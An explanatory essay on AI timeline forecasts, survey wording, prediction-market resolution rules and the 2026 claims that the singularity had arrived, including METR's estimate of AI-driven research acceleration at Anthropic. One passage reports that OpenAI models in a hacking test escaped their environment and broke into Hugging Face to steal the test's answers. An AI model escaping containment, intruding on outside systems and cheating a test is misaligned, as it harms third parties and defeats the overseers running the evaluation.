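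The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast several milestones, including the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's timelines became slightly shorter in August.

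The test for an automated coder resembles Cotra's parity, since both compare the effect of losing the people with the effect of losing the AI. A company could pass it while its engineers still did important work that AI could not do. Coding is also just one part of AI research, so an automated coder could exist for years before AI designed its successor without human help.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast the arrival of a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. All of them expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

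The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

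Their methods still gave different dates. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, while extrapolating how much employees said AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulated futures in its existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. All three forecasts were for the same event, so the choice of method accounted for more than a year of the spread.

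The group's forecasts had recently moved in the opposite direction. Its December model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that revision as a delay, with superintelligence expected in 2034. Within a year, the group gave substantial odds to AI at or near that level before 2028. It is hard to have much confidence in any single date when the forecasts move so far, though the latest change at least followed new evidence about what was happening inside a laboratory.

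The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the shift towards earlier dates was right, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this in *Quickly, There's No Time* as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, but the condition about a slowdown could account for some of it. Suppose someone thinks the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and no chance with one, and that there is an 80% chance of no slowdown. Their overall figure is 48%. They could say "likely" with the condition and "under 50%" without it, and both would describe the same forecast.

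### Two survey dates 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes merely from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." AI Impacts has also asked when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

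| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations, in the last column, should therefore never be later than the date for tasks, in the column before it, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later.

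*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, whether or not any company automated them. Some respondents may have pictured deployment anyway. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and phrasing may contribute.

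The gap is unlikely to come from a difference between pessimists and optimists. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others about labour. If it had asked everyone both questions, many would probably have noticed the inconsistency and changed one of their answers. It is unclear which answer they would have changed, so it would be a mistake to treat 2042 as the researchers' real opinion and 2098 as an error.

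The surveys also include three questions about an intelligence explosion. One concerns the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a majority in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct.

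The other two questions are about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence exists. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines "vastly better" than people at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. AI Impacts counted vastly cheaper machines as vastly better, so these last figures may overstate how likely researchers thought a huge jump in intelligence was.

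A journalist looking for AI researchers' estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion could have picked anything from 10% to 80% from one survey. The researchers' answers were consistent with each other, because a tenfold speed-up over thirty years is much more plausible than machines that surpass everyone within two years. Reporting that "80% expect an intelligence explosion" would also be wrong, because 80% is the probability that the median researcher gave, not the share of researchers who expect one.

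The figures also have weaknesses unrelated to wording. AI Impacts invited authors from six leading AI publication venues to take the latest survey, and about 10% responded. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so they predate all AI progress made in 2026.

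### Separating wording from belief

When similar people at the same time give different dates for different events, the wording probably explains the difference, as with the 56-year gap. When the wording stays the same and the dates change, it is more likely that beliefs have changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The move from 2059 to 2042 for every task therefore mostly reflects a change in what researchers expected, although different people answered each time. Lifland's move from about 2030 to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher is also a change of belief.

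Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026. This too looks like a change of belief, if his standard for AGI stayed the same.

A definition can change while its name stays the same. Cunningham records two earlier versions of the superhuman AI researcher. In April 2025, it had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December, it had to work 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents. The November 2026 version has neither number and is based on which team a company would rather keep. Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 may therefore differ partly because the event was redefined, and not only because forecasters changed their minds.

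The most convincing sign that two groups of forecasters disagree about more than definitions is that one gives an earlier date for a harder event. AI that can automate all white-collar work would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AGI, or come very close. Lifland and colleagues gave such AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, whereas the institute's experts gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. An easier definition cannot explain the earlier forecast, because the AI Futures Project's milestone is, if anything, the harder one. The experts answered about six months before METR's estimate, so their forecasts might have moved closer if the institute had asked them again. But the gap is more than two decades, and it is probably mostly due to a difference in belief.

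Clark and Kurzweil, by contrast, may not disagree. An AI system could build its successor in 2028 without producing the enormous amount of machine intelligence that Kurzweil expects in 2045.

People who agree on the event and on how fast AI will improve can also give different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that some people expect AGI later because they think test scores are less informative about it, not because they expect the scores to rise more slowly. A better forecast of test scores would not settle this difference of belief.

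Calling someone's timelines "short" or "long" can be misleading. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder slightly earlier than Lifland did, and AI better than top experts at nearly everything slightly later. The commenter expected a longer gap between the two milestones, so neither person had the shorter timeline overall.

The choice of event affects survey answers even when nobody has to give a date. From 1 to 9 October 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 people who had published on AI which milestones had already been reached. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement existed, 22.3% said that AGI did, and 5.9% said that superintelligence did. The first two figures differ by about four people, which means little in so small an online sample, but the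 much lower figure for superintelligence probably reflects a real difference.

### How to settle a question about an explosion

Resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecasting question, define the event being forecast. They are especially important for an "intelligence explosion" because definitions of the term differ. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI building better AI, faster each time, leading to exponential growth in capabilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) requires years of advances to happen in months or less. A steady doubling of capabilities every two years would be exponential growth, but it would not fit years of advances into months.

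Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* has much more detailed rules. It resolves to yes if two things happen within some five-year period before 2040. Better software alone must make AI at least about 100 times as capable for the same hardware cost. By the later part of the period, AI must also do most of the thinking in leading AI research (roughly 50–80% or more), though people can still set the goals. The price was 66% in a thinly traded market.

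A hundredfold improvement sounds explosive, but over five years it requires a factor of only

$$100^{1/5} \approx 2.5 \text{ a year}.$$

Several of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected are already at least that high. If software improved threefold every year, it would improve 243-fold in five years without accelerating. Those estimates measure computing power saved in training, which is not quite the same as broad capability, but the number in the rules barely distinguishes an explosion from progress at its current rate.

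The forecast therefore depends mostly on the condition about who does the thinking, which is harder to measure. Manifold's rules list, as one kind of evidence, a report by a major laboratory that AI wrote most of the code it added to its core training software. Anthropic now reports something close to this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, as of November 2026. But the rules also cover who proposed the ideas and designed the experiments, which can't be determined from the share of code AI wrote.

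Manifold's other question, about an intelligence explosion before 2035, requires AI to go far beyond human ability and excludes a leap that ends in a plateau. A third question, made up for comparison, could ask whether world output will exceed its previous annual peak by 30% in any year before 2040, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. The three would settle differently on each of these invented outcomes:

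| Outcome | Software explosion by 2040 | Intelligence explosion before 2035 | 30% growth before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2028 to 2033, AI does 80% of the research and its ideas clearly speed up later rounds. Software improves 300-fold, then progress stops slightly above human level. | Yes | No | No |
| AI designs ever better chips, and by 2034 it is far beyond human ability. Software improves only 20-fold. The economy grows by 6% a year. | No | Yes | No |
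| People design the AI that runs robot factories, and the robots build more robots. Output grows by 35% in 2038. | No | No | Yes |

The chip outcome is the most awkward one for the software question because AI clearly builds better AI and the result is superintelligence, yet the question resolves to no, since the gains came mainly from hardware. That is reasonable for a question about software, but quoting the question's price as the probability of the singularity would be a serious mistake.

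### Precise rules and human judges

More precise criteria make it easier for people to agree on the answer, but they can miss the event that made the question interesting. A system that outperformed scientists in every field would not meet the criteria for Metaculus's stronger AGI question if it could not assemble the model car. It could also fall short if nobody gave it the test.

Prediction markets on ordinary news have often had this problem, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects examples. After the United States bombed Venezuela and captured its president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an offensive intended to establish control over territory. Kalshi, a rival market, had promised to settle a bet on the size of the Oscars audience using the first figures in a major news source. It kept to a preliminary number from the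 *New York Times* even after the newspaper published a higher one the next day.

A precise rule can also give someone a reason to tamper with the evidence. Polymarket once used a research institute's maps to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Shortly before the deadline, a false Russian advance appeared on the map, then disappeared after the market paid out. The institute said it had not approved the change. If a market worth millions depended on one AI benchmark, a company could train its model for that benchmark, or one of its employees could trade on an unpublished score.

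Broad criteria avoid some of these traps because they leave more to a judge. On Kalshi, a staff member decides. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners. This rewards people for voting as they expect others to vote, which usually means voting for the truth, but not always. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the voters changed sides several times over one jacket. Everyone could see the jacket and disagreed only about whether it was a suit, whereas with the singularity people would also disagree about the evidence.

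Manifold's software question sets numerical conditions but also relies on its creator's judgment. The creator considers all the public evidence, decides what a "reasonable, well-informed observer" would conclude, and should settle on no if it is unclear whether AI-driven software research was a major cause. If AI does 80% of the research while software keeps improving at its old rate of three times a year, both numerical conditions could be met and the answer would still depend on how the creator interprets the history. The market's price is therefore partly a guess about the creator's verdict, like a forecast of what historians will say.

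Writing longer rules for resolving a prediction market helps only up to a point, since nobody can list every possible future in advance. Asking several narrow questions, each with a date and a way to check the answer, is probably better. One could cover how fast software improves on fixed hardware, another whether research continues when people stop choosing the experiments, and a third how much the world economy produces. These questions could still miss something important, but traders would not have to guess which event a judge would call the singularity.

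## The 2026 claims that the singularity has arrived, tested

Elon Musk and Sam Altman said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and Demis Hassabis said it was near. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, wrote that as far as he knew, none of the chief executives making such claims had defined the word, and nobody but him had asked them to. To test the claims, we have to infer a definition from what each speaker said and what he was reacting to.

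### From January to November

In January, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that AI coding tools had let him finish more projects over one holiday than in the previous ten years. Musk responded to this one account of faster work by saying that 2026 was the year of the singularity, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat.

Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis also described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for it. The foothills metaphor implies that the singularity is still ahead, so Hassabis was predicting it rather than claiming it had begun.

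On 22 July, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". Live Science reports that he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. Three days later, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added that he had waited for this his whole life, according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026).

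ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's technology had hacked another company days before Altman's claim. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards deliberately weakened. According to OpenAI, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

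Altman had explained his view more carefully in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He said AI was already helping researchers develop better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that no AI system was updating its own code completely autonomously. He expected progress to follow a smooth exponential curve and each new wonder to soon become routine. He also predicted that AI would probably produce novel insights in 2026, and that robots might be able to do tasks in the real world in 2027.

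Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory. The clearest problem is that Altman says what to expect in 2027, which he could not have known if humanity had passed an event horizon in Vinge's sense. The podcast remark makes more sense as shorthand for the gradual process described in the rest of the essay. By Altman's own account, that process was under way a year earlier, so he wasn't announcing anything that had happened in July.

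On 20 November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He did not name a model or give specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

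*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) made a fuller case from the events of the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI had posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A historian had used GPT-6 Astra to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. If these results hold up, they show that AI is contributing to research in several fields at once, but they are not evidence that AI is improving AI.

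By then, some technology leaders were talking about recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to The Random Archivist, in *2027*. He said that researchers and models were working together on the next models. In late November, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt reportedly called the gains from RSI "so shocking, I can't keep up with it". *What is the singularity?* (Mark, 2026) reproduces his remark from another person's post on X, and the quote does not include the word "singularity".

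### What the critics and supporters replied

Business Insider asked several experts about Altman's claim, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it. He cited Altman's comment a month earlier that AI might not handle a "significant fraction" of the company's research until March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville answered, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

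Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems cannot keep learning as they work. The Week quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get whatever purpose they have from people. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group said that a genuine singularity would involve AI setting its own goals. None of the main definitions requires this. The machine in Good's argument could start an intelligence explosion just by following an instruction to design a better machine, and Good hoped it would be docile.

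The author James Barrat agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had launched the exercise and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Jon Crowcroft blamed incompetent network security. Even if Barrat is right, a program can escape human control without being very intelligent. In 1988, the Morris worm, a short program that could not improve itself, spread across the early internet beyond its author's control.

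Marcus also tried several definitions of the singularity. He saw no age of abundance and no merging of people with AI through brain implants. In his view, people could still foresee the near future and switch AI off, and no system exceeded human experts at everything. He also said employers were quietly rehiring people after boasting that AI had replaced them. Rehiring is relevant to claims about an economic transformation, but AI could be improving itself inside a laboratory while other companies were still hiring.

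Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had claimed in March that AGI was here, but The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of language models, replied to Musk's November post that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

| Speaker | Has it arrived? | Definition his words suggest |
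|---|---|---|
| Musk, January | Yes, or during 2026 | A break in trend in how fast people can work |
| Hassabis, May | Not yet | A later event that he did not specify |
| Musk, July | Yes | AI going beyond what people can predict or control |
| Altman, July | Yes | Gradual acceleration, with AI helping to improve AI |
| Musk, November | Yes | The arrival of superintelligence |
| Schmidt, November | Not stated | Self-improvement, in a loose sense |
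| Barrat | Yes | Loss of control |
| Russell | No | AI doing much of AI research |
| Yampolskiy | No | Something more than rapid progress |
| Bostrom | "First stirrings" only | Self-improvement by systems that keep learning |
| Agrawal | No | AI with purposes of its own |
| Marcus | No | Several, including Good's |
| Crowcroft | No | Something more than tools that make better tools |
| Huang | No | Something other than AGI |
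| LeCun | No | Superintelligence that includes physical skills |

### How much of AI research AI does

The best evidence for testing most of these claims comes from the AI companies, much of it self-reported. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

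In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By its definition, the intern can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim is also OpenAI's own assessment. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

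Both companies were describing delegation, with people still choosing the work. In Anthropic's experiments, AI did well when the goal was clear. Shivam reports that in one test, Claude Mythos Preview made training code about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled human made it about four times as fast. On an AI safety research problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic said Claude was still much worse at choosing its own goals.

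These figures do not show how much faster AI as a whole is improving. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, has a threshold for that. The company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

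Anthropic said in its August risk report that its pace had increased by "less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, though it thought AI had helped keep the pace high.

METR came to a slightly different view after seeing the private version of that report. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, ten days before Altman's podcast, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

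Doubling the pace also doesn't show that feedback can sustain itself. A laboratory could double its pace once, with a large contribution from AI, and then continue at the new pace without speeding up again. In their September paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and his co-authors estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself, though it was growing stronger.

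### What changed in November

The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. It judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. It also published a measurement from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which showed that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

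That interval understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4 times. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

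Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further problems that METR acknowledged. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment for its work and reached its conclusions independently, but outsiders cannot check its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

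Anthropic then changed its position. On 10 November, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't think that model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The August finding no longer describes Anthropic's view, but the statement to investors is partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough for anyone else to assess it.

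Even a modest acceleration in AI's overall progress implies that researchers are working much faster. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software normally contributes a share $s$ of progress and the growth of computing power stays the same, doubling the total requires software to improve $m$ times as fast, where

$$sm + (1-s) = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

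If software contributes half of normal progress, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, and AI speeds up only the labour, she has to square that range, giving four to nine. Allowing also for ideas becoming harder to find, she arrives at a rough guess of ten.

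In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a similar figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a large gain for one person may not speed up the whole company as much.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, since better models will speed up researchers even more. Her calculation also shows why each further increase in pace is harder. If software contributes half of normal progress, quadrupling the original pace requires software to improve seven times as fast and researchers to work 49 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI might provide such an increase quickly, but the fact that it provided the first doubling doesn't establish that it will.

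### A verdict under each definition

The singularity has begun, probably well before 2026, on the loosest self-improvement definition, which only requires AI to speed up AI research. It has not begun on the stricter definition, which requires that people no longer be a bottleneck and that the gains compound. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". It is much less clear whether the gains are compounding, because one year at about twice the old pace shows that progress became faster, but not that it will keep getting faster.

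As far as anyone can tell, the AI industry is not at an inflection point in the strict sense, which would mean that progress was at its fastest and about to slow down. None of the people announcing the singularity believe that. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this. Anthropic does seem to have had a break in trend in October 2025, but it was about as large as the one Epoch AI found in April 2024. Anyone who accepts a break of this size as the singularity would have to explain why the singularity didn't happen in April 2024.

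World output has been growing by about 3% a year, far below the proposed thresholds of 20% or 30%. AI companies are growing much faster. TV3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is about a twelvefold rise, but the company's revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy.

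If the arrival of AGI is the singularity, whether it has happened depends on how AGI is defined. Huang's claim would mean that it has. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it probably hasn't, because Bostrom describes a weakness in AI systems, that every day is their first day at work, which closely resembles the long-term memory problem that took a tenth off GPT-5's score. If AGI only triggers the singularity, the singularity hasn't happened, since nobody has shown that runaway self-improvement or general superintelligence exists.

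Musk's November claim is closest to Vinge's 1993 definition, which requires intelligence greater than human. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a major achievement if the proof holds up, but it would be evidence of superhuman ability in one field, with a mathematician involved, and Good required all-round superiority. LeCun is right that success in mathematics does not show success at everything, though his example of driving is less decisive than it looks, because a machine could be a superhuman scientist and still drive poorly.

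Nor have people reached an event horizon. Vinge's definition concerns events that no human could foresee or understand, whereas forecasters expected the acceleration but underestimated its size. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is less than twice as high. That is a large error for anyone planning safety measures, but an ordinary one in forecasting, and the forecasters corrected it once they had new data.

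Under the retrospective-consensus definition, no one can judge the claims yet. Musk and Altman could turn out to be right if historians later date the singularity to 2026, but neither can know that now.

### Banning the word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal.

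In William James's classic example from 1907, a squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks around the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Some people say that the man goes round the squirrel and others deny it. Once they stop saying "goes round", they have nothing left to argue about, because everyone agrees that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind its back.

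Altman's dispute with Russell looks much the same, in that they disagree about what to call the present situation. Without the word "singularity", Altman claims that AI helps people build better AI and that progress is fast. Russell did not dispute this, but objected that AI was not yet doing a large part of the research. Altman's forecast for 2028 implies that he agrees with Russell about this.

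Musk and LeCun would have to drop both "singularity" and "superintelligence" to make their disagreement clear, because both words are ambiguous. Musk would then say that AI has helped to prove something mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, and LeCun would say that robots cannot match an untrained child. These claims could both be true. Their real disagreement is probably about how far current methods can go, since LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

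Barrat and Marcus could similarly stop using the word "control". They would presumably agree that AI agents got into a company's computers without permission, and that OpenAI could still turn those agents off. They would still disagree about whether people will be able to stop more capable systems.

Most of the remaining disagreements are about the future. Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2028, while Marcus does not expect a singularity this decade. Cotra thinks the current acceleration could compound into superintelligence within about a year if a simple extrapolation holds, but other researchers expect bottlenecks to slow it down. Events can test these predictions, whereas no observation in July could have settled the disagreement between Altman and Russell.

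### Are executives just promoting their companies?

Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue that the idea of conscious machines helps companies promote AI products. The executives do have a financial motive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public, according to TV3.lt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan. Investors who thought this self-improvement had already started would probably pay more for the shares.

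However, executives have not always chosen the definition that would help them most. Months before selling shares, Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that designs its successor on its own, and said this had not happened and was not inevitable. Huang, whose company sold the chips, dismissed talk of the singularity altogether. Altman's remark was consistent with an essay he had written a year earlier, so he did not invent a loose definition to distract people from the Hugging Face attack.

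The charge is more convincing against Musk. He declared the singularity in January in response to a programmer's productive holiday, in July in response to hacks and mathematics, and in November in response to a claimed proof. If it had arrived by July, it is odd that he was welcoming people to it in November. He seems to apply the term to whatever has most recently impressed him, so his announcements provide almost no evidence beyond the events that prompted them. This doesn't prove that he was trying to promote his companies, since he may simply have been excited.

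Executives could reply, with some justification, that critics choose strict definitions so that they can deny how much has changed. If a critic adds a new requirement after each success, no result can prove him wrong. LeCun answered a claim about mathematics by asking for a self-driving car, and he has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Marcus's tests for AGI include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays.

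But this does not explain the replies of Russell and Yampolskiy, who have both warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic and have no obvious reason to make it look less impressive. Good's demanding standard dates from the 1960s, long before anyone could have chosen it to belittle current AI. People who announce the singularity are claiming that something has happened, so it is reasonable to expect them to say what it is.

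### Whether to drop the term

If people can state every real disagreement without the word "singularity", they could stop using it, as many AI alignment researchers already have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, when it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought the institute's annual conference.

Dropping the word "singularity" would remove a name that has at least nine meanings and encourages people to look for a single dramatic moment, but its replacements can be just as vague. Three accounts of the same acceleration at Anthropic treat "recursive self-improvement" differently. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, wrote that if Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company had "largely met its own definition" of the term, although that definition requires full autonomy. Rodriguez,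 in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the process as AI doing more of the work on each new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* requires that no human intervene at all.

People need a name for the whole subject, and newspapers are unlikely to give up "singularity". It is more practical to keep the word as the name of the topic but avoid it in claims that something has happened. Someone who thinks AI research is speeding up can state by how much, over what period and how much of the work people still do. Anthropic's threshold specifies some of these details, so METR could calculate a figure of 1.97 and the two organisations could discuss whether that was close enough to 2.
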